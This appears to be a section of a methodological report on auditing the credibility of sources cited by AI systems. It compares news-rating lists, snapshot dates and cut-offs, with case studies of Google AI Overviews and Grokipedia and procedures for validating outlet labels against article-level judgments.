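- **It leaves out the largest list.** NewsGuard does not allow others to publish aggregates that include its scores. At least 1,806 of the 11,520 domains had a rating from NewsGuard alone, so their published scores come almost entirely from the model. The authors report very similar results when they include NewsGuard.
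- **It partly measures political bias.** The analysis used 16 sets of ratings, because some sources rate more than one quality. Among them are MBFC's and Ad Fontes's ratings of how unbiased an outlet is. A partisan outlet can therefore get a lower score than a centrist one with equally accurate articles, which also affects the quality results in Yang's audit.
- **It is old.** The ratings date from 2022, but Yang applied them to answers from 2025.

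Averaging reduces errors that only one rater makes, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reduce biases that all the raters share. Iffy and the list by Lasser and colleagues both draw on MBFC's ratings, so an MBFC error can enter the published aggregate through three of its five sources.

### What a change of list did to earlier findings

In *Higher Ground?*, Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020) tested how far findings about fake news in the 2016 US presidential election depended on which list of sites was used. They analysed about a million tweets that mentioned Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump and linked to news sites. They paired each of five lists of fake-news sites with each of three lists of mainstream ones, which gave 15 versions of every result.

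Across five lists of fake-news sites, about half of the sites appeared on only one list and 5.7% appeared on all five. The similarity score for two lists is the number of sites on both divided by the number on either. The lists from MBFC and the Daily Dot, an online news site, scored only 0.08. But MBFC listed 1,183 sites and the Daily Dot 175, so the score would have been only 0.15 even if MBFC had included every site on the Daily Dot's list. A score of 0.08 means the lists shared about 100 sites, more than half of the Daily Dot's list. Low overlap between two lists may therefore reflect their sizes more than disagreement about particular sites.

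The share of tweets that linked to fake news ranged from less than 3% to more than 40%, depending on the lists used. Most of the difference came from sites that publish both true and false stories. Without them, the range narrowed to between 1.3% and 20.1%. These mixed sites were popular, so the decision about how to classify them affected a large part of the data. The treatment of MBFC's "Mixed" outlets raises the same problem in AI audits.

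All 15 versions showed fake news increasing during the general election campaign. They also showed fake-news sites giving more attention than mainstream sites to Clinton's emails, and less to the election contest itself. The effect of scandals was less certain, since fake news rose afterwards with some lists and fell with others. The choice of mainstream list made little difference to any of the results. Bozarth and colleagues advise researchers to choose lists that give different results, such as MBFC's and PolitiFact's, because comparing two similar lists would show little of the possible range.

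Lasser and colleagues used a second list to check a finding about members of the US Congress. They first scored the links in politicians' tweets with NewsGuard, counting domains that scored below 60 as untrustworthy, then repeated the analysis with their own list, which combines ratings from nine fact-checking and academic sources.

| Party and list | Untrustworthy links, 2016–2018 | Untrustworthy links, 2020–2022 |
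|---|---|---|
| Republicans, NewsGuard | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| Republicans, second list | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| Democrats, NewsGuard | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Democrats, second list | 1.0% | 0.4% |

With both lists, the share roughly doubled among Republicans and did not rise among Democrats. But the second list gives Republican percentages more than twice as high as NewsGuard's, even though the two lists agree closely on the 1,677 domains that appear in both (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

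The higher percentages could come from sites that only one of the lists includes. They could also come from a few popular outlets that the lists rate differently, because the agreement figure counts each domain once, however many links it received. Evaluators should also calculate agreement weighted by the number of links.

*From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* by Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022) applied NewsGuard's ratings from March 2022 to tweets going back to 2011. The ratings covered between 20% and 60% of the links, and the proportion rose steadily over the period, so a change in average quality could partly reflect which links had a rating. Coverage was about the same for both parties, so comparisons between them are safer than comparisons over time.

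### What a change of date does

NewsGuard's list has changed a great deal since 2019. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) examined monthly snapshots of the list from March 2019 to September 2024. According to a summary of the paper, the list grew from 2,375 to 12,288 sources and the average score fell from 71.8 to 63.6.

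The average fell mainly because NewsGuard added poorly rated sites, not because it lowered existing scores. If the original sources kept their average of 71.8, the roughly 9,900 new ones must have averaged about 62. Adding such sites can make an AI system seem to get worse when its citations have not changed. If a little-known hoax site is unrated in an old snapshot, a citation to it is left out of the calculation. Under a newer snapshot that includes the site, the same citation counts as unreliable.

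NewsGuard reviewed each source every 249 days on average, but a source's score changed only about every 570 days. Lühring and colleagues found that coverage and scores had been relatively stable since 2022, particularly for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. They counted a country as stable if its number of sources grew by less than 5% and its scores changed little over six months.

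Even rare changes matter when they affect a popular outlet near the cut-off. The paper repeats the study of politicians' tweets with six snapshots of NewsGuard's list. The share of Republicans' links that went to untrustworthy sites was 2% to 3% with some snapshots and about 8% with others. The share for the AfD, a far-right German party, roughly doubled with the 2024 snapshot. Almost all of this increase came from the tabloid Bild, whose score had crossed the cut-off. Average scores stayed stable across the snapshots.

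Fox News also fell below the cut-off, from a green rating in 2019 to 57 points in the 2022 data that Lin and colleagues used.

An evaluator should use a snapshot of the ratings from about the same time as the answers. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used NewsGuard's March 2025 snapshot to score the sources that AI models cited. Two of the OpenAI search models it tested date from the same month.

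### Cut-offs and average scores

A share based on a cut-off is less stable than an average score. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 citations to rated outlets, with 50 going to unreliable outlets and 40 to a newspaper with 62.5 points. NewsGuard then decides that the newspaper no longer discloses who is in charge and deducts 5 points. With a cut-off of 60, the unreliable share rises from 5% to 9%, but the average score falls by only 0.2 points (0.04 × 5).

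An outlet can fall below the cut-off of 60 even if its score is not very close to it. Any outlet with fewer than 82 points would do so if it failed NewsGuard's 22-point criterion on false content.

In the Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*, Lasser recommends using the continuous score where possible. However, an average score can hide a small number of very bad sources. A system that cites only outlets with 90 points averages 90, and so does one that gives nine in ten citations to outlets with 100 points and the rest to outlets with 0. The second system exposes its users to far worse sites. An evaluator should report the average together with the share of citations below each of two or three cut-offs.

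An evaluator can also leave out the middle of the scale. *Misinformation and Polarization around COVID-19 vaccines in France, Germany, and Italy* (2024) counts outlets with 30 points or less as low in credibility and those with 60 or more as high, because most of the scores in its data fell into these two groups. An outlet's score then has to change by at least 30 points to move it from one group to the other. But this method removes outlets such as the Daily Wire (49.5 points) and China Daily (44.5), so the evaluator should report how many citations it excludes.

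The choice of cut-off also changes how outlets are classified under the aggregate rating by Lin and colleagues. Fox News (0.53), Common Dreams (0.54) and MSNBC (0.59) count as high-quality under Yang's cut-off of 0.5, but all three would count as low-quality under a cut-off of 0.6.

### Google's AI Overviews on four lists

Two large studies differ on whether Google's AI Overviews cite better sources than its ordinary results do. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite more low-credibility sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found the opposite after submitting 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026. The sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.732 on the aggregate rating by Lin and colleagues, compared with 0.611 for the links on the first page of results.

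Xu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with three other ratings: MBFC's, those by Lasser and colleagues, and a score by Burdisso and colleagues that estimates reliability from the links between news sites. For each, they kept only the domains that also had an aggregate rating, so that both ratings covered the same citations. The differences in the table come from unrounded averages.

| Domains included | Rating used | AI Overviews | First page | Difference |
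|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated by aggregate and MBFC | Aggregate | 0.742 | 0.608 | +0.133 |
| Rated by aggregate and MBFC | MBFC | 0.696 | 0.590 | +0.106 |
| Rated by aggregate and Lasser | Aggregate | 0.835 | 0.827 | +0.008 |
| Rated by aggregate and Lasser | Lasser | 0.886 | 0.874 | +0.013 |
| Rated by aggregate and Burdisso | Aggregate | 0.791 | 0.786 | +0.005 |
| Rated by aggregate and Burdisso | Burdisso | 0.669 | 0.677 | −0.007 |

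The paper concludes that the advantage of AI Overviews persists with MBFC and Lasser but not with Burdisso, where the small difference is not statistically significant. In the table, however, the choice of domains affects the difference much more than the choice of rating. Changing the rating for the same domains moves the difference by less than 0.03, while changing the domains and keeping the aggregate rating shrinks it from 0.133 to 0.008 or less.

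Social media platforms probably explain this. They supply 49.9% of the first-page links but only 14.2% of the citations in AI Overviews, and the aggregate rating gives Facebook a low score of 0.407. If the Lasser and Burdisso ratings omit most of these platforms, they mainly compare news sites, where the two sets of results are nearly equal. Lin and colleagues left Facebook and YouTube out of their analysis because people don't usually consider them news sites. Repeating the comparison without platforms would show how much of the advantage comes from them.

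The advantage also depends on how many first-page links are counted. If only the first three are counted, the ordinary results average 0.753 and AI Overviews 0.736. Because many users look no further than the first few links, the claim in the paper's abstract that AI Overviews cite more credible domains is too general. The paper later states that the sources are not consistently more credible.

The choice of list alone can't explain why the two studies disagree, since Xu and colleagues got results in the same direction with MBFC's ratings as with the aggregate. The studies also used different searches, countries and years, and Aral and colleagues grouped medium-credibility outlets with low-credibility ones. To find the cause, someone would have to apply both methods to the same citations.

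### Grokipedia on two lists

Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI system Grok, on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared the sources of 883,858 Grokipedia articles with those of the matching English Wikipedia articles, using both Wikipedia's list of perennial sources and the aggregate rating by Lin and colleagues.

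| Share of all citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| "Generally reliable" on Wikipedia's list | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| "Generally unreliable" on Wikipedia's list | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted by Wikipedia | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Aggregate rating of 0.6 or higher | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Aggregate rating of 0.2 or lower | About 0.01% | 0.03% |

Wikipedia's list gives Wikipedia an advantage because Wikipedia's editors try to follow it. The aggregate rating shows the same pattern, and it is a useful check because those editors did not produce it. Grokipedia also cites the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site Infowars 34 times, while the matching Wikipedia articles cite neither.

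Neither list rates most of the citations, which makes Grokipedia's lower share of reliable sources hard to interpret. Grokipedia cites more academic and government sites, which lists of news outlets often omit. A system that replaced newspaper articles with journal articles would lower its share of well-rated news sources even if its sources were no worse overall.

This can't explain why the share of unreliable sources rose. Among sources that Wikipedia's editors have judged, Wikipedia cites about 4.4 reliable ones for every unreliable one (12.7 / 2.9), and Grokipedia cites about 1.4 (7.7 / 5.4). So the conclusion that Grokipedia uses poor sources more often is well supported, at least among the sources the lists cover.

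The gap between Grokipedia and Wikipedia depends on what the evaluator counts. Blacklisted sites receive nearly four times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia, but the share of articles that cite at least one is nine times as large (5.5% compared with 0.6%). Grokipedia has about twice as many citations in total, so each article has more chances to include a blacklisted site. The share of citations is therefore a better measure of how well a system selects its sources, although the share of articles describes what readers may encounter.

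The cut-off also leaves some sources of doubtful quality out of the lowest group. Grokipedia cites Breitbart 566 times, but these citations do not count because Breitbart's aggregate rating, 0.30, is above the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.4 would include them.

### A robustness routine

An evaluator can test an audit against these choices in a few steps, most of which only require repeating the lookup.

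1. **Save the citations.** Every rerun should use the same ones. When Xu and colleagues repeated a search on a later date and got another AI Overview, the two cited exactly the same pages in only 0.24% of cases. Collecting new answers would mix changes in the system with changes in the list.
2. **Use a second list that does not draw on the first.** NewsGuard and the aggregate by Lin and colleagues make a reasonable pair, because the published aggregate leaves NewsGuard out. MBFC and the aggregate do not. Run each list on all the domains it rates, and then both lists on the domains they share. If the result changes only in the first comparison, the cause is coverage.
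3. **Check which regions the lists cover.** Angermaier and colleagues found genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India among the most-shared domains that NewsGuard had not rated. A second list with the same gaps would not reveal the problem.
4. **Use two snapshots.** One should date from the time of the answers and the other from about a year earlier. Repeating the comparison with only the domains in both snapshots separates changed scores from newly added sites. For answers collected over a long period, Luehring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness*, suggest matching dates dynamically, so that each citation gets the score that was current at the time.
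5. **Try several cut-offs and calculate the average score.** With NewsGuard, 40, 60 and 75 correspond to the company's own bands. List the most-cited outlets just above and below each cut-off.

Suppose an evaluator compares two systems and gets these results, which are hypothetical.

| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, current, below 60 | 5% | 8% |
| NewsGuard, one year earlier, below 60 | 3% | 7% |
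| NewsGuard, current, below 40 | 2% | 4% |
| NewsGuard, current, below 75 | 14% | 13% |
| Aggregate rating, below 0.5 | 9% | 12% |
| NewsGuard, current, average score | 91 | 88 |

System A does better than B in every test except the one with a cut-off of 75. The evaluator can report that A cites unreliable outlets less often than B on both lists and both dates. Reporting only that 5% of A's citations are unreliable would be wrong, because the figure is 3% with last year's snapshot and 9% with the other list. The result reverses at 75 because A cites outlets with scores between 60 and 75 more often than B does. The evaluator should look up which outlets these are, since one popular newspaper could account for all of these citations.

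## When an outlet's score misjudges the article

Changing the list, the date or the cut-off tests an outlet's score, but does not show whether that score fits the article an AI system cited. When the system cites a poor article from a well-rated outlet, the evaluator counts the citation as good, and the system looks better than it is. A sound article from a poorly rated outlet counts as a bad citation and makes the system look worse than it is.

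### Poor articles from well-rated outlets

Opinion pieces can easily cause the first error, because a newspaper can keep a high score while its columnists present only one side of the evidence. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from The Hill, an American political news site. Before the 2020 election, The Hill ran a piece headlined "Vote-by-mail would create chaos and distrust in November", which blamed postal voting for fraud and cited only research that supported this view. An AI answer that relied on this piece would get the same credit as one that relied on The Hill's news reports.

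Advertisers also pay for pages on news sites. A sponsored article about a food supplement can share a domain with the newspaper's health reporting. Even if the site labels the article as advertising, a model that summarizes the page may omit the label.

Sections of the same newspaper can also differ in quality. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles a month, including 50 about health, and 20% of the health articles and 1% of the others are misleading. Only about 2% of its articles are misleading overall, so it probably deserves a high score. But a chatbot that answers medical questions would draw on the health articles, and one in five of those is misleading.

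An outlet that corrects its errors promptly keeps its score, but an AI answer based on the uncorrected article still contains the error. An evaluator who opens the page a month later will see only the corrected text, so evaluators need a copy of each page as it was when the AI answered.

An accurate article can support a false conclusion. Goel and colleagues describe a Washington Post article headlined "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was true, but mainly because most Americans had been vaccinated. If 900 of 1,000 people are vaccinated, and the disease kills 1% of the vaccinated and 5% of the unvaccinated, then nine vaccinated and five unvaccinated people die. The vaccinated make up 64% of the deaths even though their risk is 80% lower. The Post later changed the headline. Users who had shared anti-vaccine articles were especially likely to share this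 one.

### Sound citations of poorly rated sites

If a site with 20 points republishes an Associated Press report word for word, an AI system that cites the copy gets 20 points, and one that cites the original gets the agency's score. The user reads the same text in both cases. An evaluator can find many of these copies by looking for the agency's name at the top or bottom of the page.

An AI system may also cite a bad site to refute it. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) looked for citations of the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. NewsGuard gives the network 7.5 points out of 100, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 prompts based on Russian disinformation to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each one in Britain and Switzerland for a total of 416 answers.

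Of these answers, 34 cited a Pravda site, but only four used the link to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected the site with disinformation. The rest were less careful and presented the site as one source among "conflicting reports".

An evaluator using NewsGuard's scores would count all 34 answers as citing an unreliable source, which is too harsh for about 20 of them. The evaluator would also overlook more serious failures, because 17 of the 21 answers that endorsed a false claim did not use a Pravda link as support. These proportions come from a small set of prompts, several about obscure claims that reputable outlets had not covered, so they may differ for ordinary questions. Most AI systems cite few very poor sites, so an evaluator can usually read all of those citations and record whether the answer endorses, reports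 or rejects each page.

### Article labels compared with outlet labels

Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, measured both errors directly. They used NewsGuard's ratings to label each outlet in the news dataset by Nørregaard and colleagues as reliable or unreliable. They then drew 1,000 articles about US politics from the first ten days of February 2018, taking 250 from each combination of political leaning (left or right) and reliability label.

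Two doctoral students in journalism, one of them a former professional fact-checker, read the articles and checked their claims against existing fact-checks, official documents and coverage in major newspapers. They removed articles that were off topic, politically neutral or impossible to verify. Of the remaining 706, they judged 516 to be mostly true, 169 to be a mixture and 21 to be mostly false. A misleading headline, or one major claim that was exaggerated, speculative or out of context, was enough to make an article a mixture.

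The researchers combined the last two groups as "fake news". "Flawed" fits better, since only 3% of the articles were mostly false. The table leaves out 44 articles from CNN and NPR, which the researchers excluded from this comparison because they classed both outlets as politically centrist.

| Outlet's label | Mostly true articles | Flawed articles | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 222 | 72 | 24% |
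| Unreliable | 250 | 118 | 32% |

The outlet's label matched the article's in 340 of 662 cases, or 51%, which Park and colleagues compare to flipping a coin. The sample's design partly explains this result. More than half of the articles came from unreliable outlets, but only 29% were flawed. Even if all 190 flawed articles had come from unreliable outlets, the labels would have matched in only 73% of cases.

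Comparing the shares of flawed articles is more informative, but outlet labels still perform poorly. An article from an unreliable outlet was only eight percentage points more likely to be flawed than one from a reliable outlet. About two-thirds of the articles from unreliable outlets were mostly true, so in this sample outlet labels marked sound articles as unreliable much more often than they marked flawed ones as reliable.

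The results for single outlets explain why the difference is so small.

| Outlet | Outlet's label | Articles | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer Report | Unreliable | 63 | 75% |
| Infowars | Unreliable | 43 | 30% |
| Breitbart | Unreliable | 80 | 23% |
| Bipartisan Report | Unreliable | 76 | 16% |
| News Busters | Reliable | 79 | 41% |
| National Review | Reliable | 37 | 24% |
| Salon | Reliable | 76 | 5% |
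| CNN | Reliable | 39 | 0% |

Palmer Report, a left-wing political site, supplied 47 of the 118 flawed articles from unreliable outlets. Without it, 23% of the articles from unreliable outlets would be flawed, slightly below the 24% for reliable outlets. News Busters, a conservative site that criticizes the media, has almost as large an effect in the other direction. An evaluator should therefore not apply the two overall shares to a different mix of outlets.

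AI systems usually cite a very different mix of outlets from the one Park and colleagues studied. Park and colleagues removed politically neutral articles, and most of their reliable outlets were partisan. The models in Yang's audit cited Reuters and the Associated Press far more often than sites like these. All 44 articles from CNN and NPR were mostly true, which suggests that a high score is a better guide for large general news organizations. Park and colleagues' study gives strong reason for caution about partisan outlets, but it does not estimate how often AI systems typically cite flawed articles.

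Outlet labels predicted political leaning much better, matching the article in 95% of cases. Removing neutral articles made a match easier, because a mildly partisan outlet publishes many of them. Park and colleagues also cite an earlier study of articles on gun policy and immigration in which more than half of the leaning labels did not match, although members of the public judged the articles in that study.

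### Health articles and fact-checked claims

Srba, Pecher and colleagues (2022), in *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset*, judged many more articles, but less carefully. They collected about 317,000 health articles from 207 websites and 3,500 fact-checked claims. One program searched the articles for the claims, and another determined whether each article supported or contradicted the claim. This produced about 51,000 article-claim pairs. A pair is true if the article supports a true claim or contradicts a false one, and false if the article does the opposite.

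Srba and colleagues took reliability labels for 70 of the websites from lists such as Media Bias/Fact Check's. The last column of the table includes only pairs that were true or false.

| Website's label | False pairs | True pairs | Other or undecided | False among decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 22% | 17% | 61% | 56% |
| Reliable | 17% | 20% | 63% | 46% |

Taken at face value, reliable health sites are wrong almost half the time. There are two reasons not to believe this.

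The first is selection. Only 11% of the articles matched any claim, and fact-checkers mostly examine claims they suspect are false. The dataset has 983 false claims and 259 true ones. An article that gives ordinary, correct advice about sleep or diet is therefore unlikely to appear in the table.

The automatic labelling is a second source of error. When the program that looked for claims found one, it was right 91% of the time in a hand-labelled sample, but it missed more than half of the claims present. The program that judged the article's position was right in 73% of test cases. Its mistakes could be especially unfair to reliable sites, which often write about false claims in order to debunk them. Suppose a site debunks 80 false claims and repeats 20. If the program mistakes a quarter of the debunkings for support and gets everything else right, the site will appear to support 40 false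 claims instead of 20.

There are signs that the program misread many debunkings. Human readers found that 28% of the articles in their sample contradicted the claim, while the program labelled 17% that way, although the two sets contain different articles. If it did misread many debunkings, the real gap between reliable and unreliable sites is wider than ten points. Srba and colleagues conclude that a website's credibility is not enough to label its articles. Their data support this but are weak evidence of how often each kind of site is wrong.

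### Accurate reports and misleading headlines

Both of these studies concern whether an article is true. Goel and colleagues instead studied how people use articles from reputable outlets to spread misleading stories. They tracked the links that more than 1.6 million US Twitter users posted between May 2018 and November 2021. They defined fake-news outlets as those that, according to NewsGuard, regularly publish false content.

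The researchers then looked for mainstream articles that people who shared fake news also shared unusually often. They compared the top 1% with other articles from the same outlets, so the outlets' scores could not explain any difference. A program extracted short narratives from every text, such as "vaccine cause shingles", and counted those that recurred in fake news or appeared in claims fact-checkers had rejected.

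The articles that people shared alongside fake news contained 0.94 of these narratives on average, compared with 0.58 in the other articles. These narratives also made up a larger share of all the narratives in an article, at 2.2% compared with 1.3%. After adjusting for the politics of the people who shared them, the articles shared alongside fake news still had 1.24 times the odds of containing such a narrative. One of the 18 comparisons, which used only outlets that NewsGuard rates as trustworthy and broad narratives from rejected claims, clearly showed no difference.

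This doesn't show that the mainstream articles were false. The program did not check whether an article endorsed a narrative, and some of the narratives are true, such as the one about Russia hacking the Democratic National Committee. When Goel and colleagues read some of the articles, they found old reports that people had reused in a new context. For example, users posted a 2017 NPR report about polio caused by vaccine strains as an argument against COVID-19 vaccines. An AI system can make the same mistake if it cites an old article to answer a question about current events.

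Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the harm done by misleading articles from mainstream outlets in a study published in Science, which MIT Sloan summarizes in *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The researchers showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. They used the results to predict the effect of each of 13,206 links that Facebook users viewed in early 2021, then multiplied that effect by the link's number of views.

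Posts that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views, and links to low-credibility domains received 5.1%. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, flagged posts lowered the average user's intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points, while unflagged posts that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

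A Chicago Tribune headline reporting that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged posts together. The article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but many people see only the headline. The Chicago Tribune scored 92 out of 100 in the NewsGuard data that Lin and colleagues used, so an evaluator would have counted a citation of this article as reliable.

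The factor of 46 compares unflagged posts with flagged ones, and the unflagged posts include some from low-credibility domains, so it does not measure the difference between well-rated and poorly rated outlets. The effects are also predictions about vaccination intentions, not records of who got vaccinated. The view counts are stronger evidence, since about 95% of views went to links outside the low-credibility domains. In data like these, even if only a small proportion of ordinary outlets' articles are misleading, those articles can reach more people than everything from the low-credibility domains.

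### The case for outlet labels

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the social network X, labels tweets by the domains they link to. It explains that when X first recommends a tweet, nobody has yet judged whether its claim is true, so the publisher's credibility is the best information available. This is a good argument for a platform that has to act immediately, but a weaker one for someone evaluating AI answers, who can take weeks to read the articles.

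*Identifying Misinformation from Website Screenshots* (Abdali, Gurav and colleagues, 2021) argues that the labels are usually right as well as convenient, because most reputable outlets avoid misinformation for fear of a damaging scandal, and sites that exist to deceive have little reason to publish real articles. The point about reputable outlets fits the results for CNN and NPR. The point about deceptive sites may hold for hoax sites, but not for the partisan sites that Park and colleagues studied, where most of the articles were mostly true.

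Abdali and colleagues also trained a program to tell reliable articles from unreliable ones by their appearance. With labels for only 5% of the articles, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 85%. However, the labels used to grade the program also came from whole domains, so a program that had only learned what unreliable websites look like would have scored well whether or not the articles were accurate.

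Park and colleagues found that a program's accuracy was about 88% in earlier work with outlet labels but 75% with article labels. They suspect that a program can do well on outlet labels by learning to recognize the outlets. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) describes the same shortcut but still uses outlet labels because they make large, varied datasets possible. The best support for using outlet labels comes from a 2022 study by Sharma, Ferrara and Liu, which, according to Park and colleagues, found that outlet labels and individual labels were largely consistent for tweets. A direct test for news articles would be to train one program on outlet labels and another on article labels, then compare both programs' results with the judgments of people who had read the articles.

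### When the errors cancel

Comparing two AI systems does not require every label to be right. Suppose a share *w* of a system's citations go to well-rated outlets. Of these citations, a share *a* lead to poor articles. Of the citations to poorly rated outlets, a share *b* lead to sound articles. Then:

True share of sound articles = w × (1 − a) + (1 − w) × b

An evaluator who looks up only the outlets reports *w*. If two systems have the same *a* and *b*, the true difference between them is:

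True difference = difference in w × (1 − a − b)

The system that looks better is therefore the better one as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, but its lead is smaller than it appears. With the shares that Park and colleagues found (24% and 68%), an apparent lead of five percentage points would be a real lead of about 0.4 points. Collecting more citations would not change this, because it would make the estimate of *w* more precise without correcting any labels.

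Suppose that system A gives 95% of its citations to well-rated outlets and system B gives 90%. In well-rated outlets, 2% of news reports and 20% of opinion pieces are poor. In poorly rated outlets, 40% of articles are sound. If opinion pieces make up 10% of each system's citations to well-rated outlets, *a* is 3.8% for both. If they make up 50% of system A's citations to those outlets, its *a* rises to 11%.

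| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to well-rated outlets | 95% | 90% |
| Sound articles, if both cite 10% opinion | 93.4% | 90.6% |
| Sound articles, if A cites 50% opinion | 86.6% | 90.6% |

In the first case, A keeps a lead of 2.8 points. For B, the two errors almost cancel, because its well-rated outlets publish about as many of the poor articles it cites as its poorly rated outlets publish of the sound ones. In the second case, A falls four points behind B, although A's outlets and their scores have not changed. B would overtake A if opinion pieces made up more than about 26% of A's citations to well-rated outlets.

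Two systems could differ like this because they use different search providers, or because one can't open paywalled articles. An evaluator can check for some of these differences without reading the articles. Many news sites, including The Hill, put the word "opinion" in the web addresses of their opinion pieces, so a program can count how many each system cites. Comparing the ages of the cited articles is almost as easy.

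### Drawing a validation sample

An evaluator has to read some articles to find out how often outlet scores misjudge them. Existing fact-checks can't replace this reading. *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset of 2,672 low-credibility domains, found claims in Google's database of fact-checks for only 67 of the domains (2.5%). Five sites accounted for about a third of the 332 claims.

A sample can be drawn and judged as follows:

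1. Choose citations at random from those each system made. Sample well-rated and poorly rated outlets separately, and take a larger proportion of the poorly rated ones, because there are usually few of them.
2. Give the raters a saved copy of each page without the name of the outlet or the AI system. Park and colleagues hid the outlet's name when their raters judged political leaning.
3. Ask the raters to record whether the article is mostly true, mixed, mostly false or impossible to verify, and whether it is a news report, an opinion piece, an advertisement or agency copy. They should also note whether the answer cites the page in order to reject it. Whether the page supports the answer's statement is a separate question.
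4. Have at least two people judge each page and discuss a practice set first.

Raters will disagree, even after practice. Park and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.91 for political leaning but only 0.73 for credibility. *A Modest Ox*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, shows how to account for such disagreement. It treats the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers as correct, then measures how often one fact-checker agrees with the most common verdict of the others. If they agreed 85% of the time, for example, an evaluator could not expect outlet scores to match the verdicts much more often than that.

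The next table shows a hypothetical sample from two systems with 1,000 rated citations each. The evaluator reads 200 articles from well-rated outlets and every article from poorly rated ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to well-rated outlets | 950 | 900 |
| Poor articles among the 200 read | 16 (8%) | 8 (4%) |
| Citations to poorly rated outlets | 50 | 100 |
| Sound articles among them | 20 (40%) | 40 (40%) |
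| Estimated share of sound articles | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| Margin of error | ±3.6 points | ±2.4 points |

For A, the estimate is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 40%, or 89.4%. Simply averaging the 250 articles would give 82%, because the evaluator read a much larger proportion of the articles from poorly rated outlets.

A's five-point lead in outlet scores has disappeared, and B's one-point lead is well within the margin of error, so the sample does not show which system cites better articles. The sample also suggests that A picks worse articles from good outlets, at 8% compared with 4% for B, but this difference could also be due to chance. Halving the margins of error would require sampling about four times as many articles from well-rated outlets, which is nearly all of the ones the systems cited.

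If a sample of 100 articles contains no poor ones, the true share of poor articles could still be as high as 3%. Articles that the raters can't verify also need their own line in the results, because dropping them could favour a system that cites a lot of opinion. Park and colleagues had to set aside 97 of 803 articles because they couldn't be verified.

The evaluator should also check which outlets the misjudged articles come from. If 12 of A's 16 poor articles came from one newspaper's health section, the evaluator could read more of that section and correct its score for this audit. If the 16 came from 16 different outlets, no change to the list would fix the problem, and the evaluator would have to rate individual articles.

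## Rating unlisted domains and individual pages

When no published list rates a domain, an evaluator can ask a language model to rate either the domain or the cited page. Each rating takes seconds, so a model can cover thousands of sites and pages that nobody has time to read. But models make mistakes that published lists don't, and some are hard to notice because the AI system being evaluated may make the same ones.

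### Asking a model to rate a domain

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) tests how well language models rate news sites from their domain names alone. The version published in 2025 covers nine models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. Each model received 7,523 domain names one at a time, without web search, and had to return a score from 0 to 1, or −1 if it had no information about the site. Yang and Menczer compared these scores with the aggregate rating by Lin and colleagues.

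Only 3,077 of the domains (40.9%) received a score from all nine models. For these, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.50 with the expert ratings and 0.79 with one another. Averaging several models would therefore help little, because they mostly make the same mistakes. If each model has a correlation of *r* with the experts and *c* with the other models, the average of *k* models has a correlation with the experts of roughly:

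r / √((1 + (k − 1) × c) / k)

With Yang and Menczer's figures, nine models together would reach about 0.55, and no number of similar models would get beyond 0.56.

Within each company's range, the larger models more often declined to rate sites, usually little-known ones, while the smaller models made more errors. In a hand check of 200 sites, some models scored sites they had failed to identify, and others confused one organization with another. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. A refusal is more useful than an invented score because the evaluator can see that the score is missing.

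Asking a model to explain its rating makes it easier to spot when the model has mistaken one source for another. Yang and Menczer requested a short explanation with every score. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) had three models classify 7,715 English-language news domains and provide explanatory keywords.

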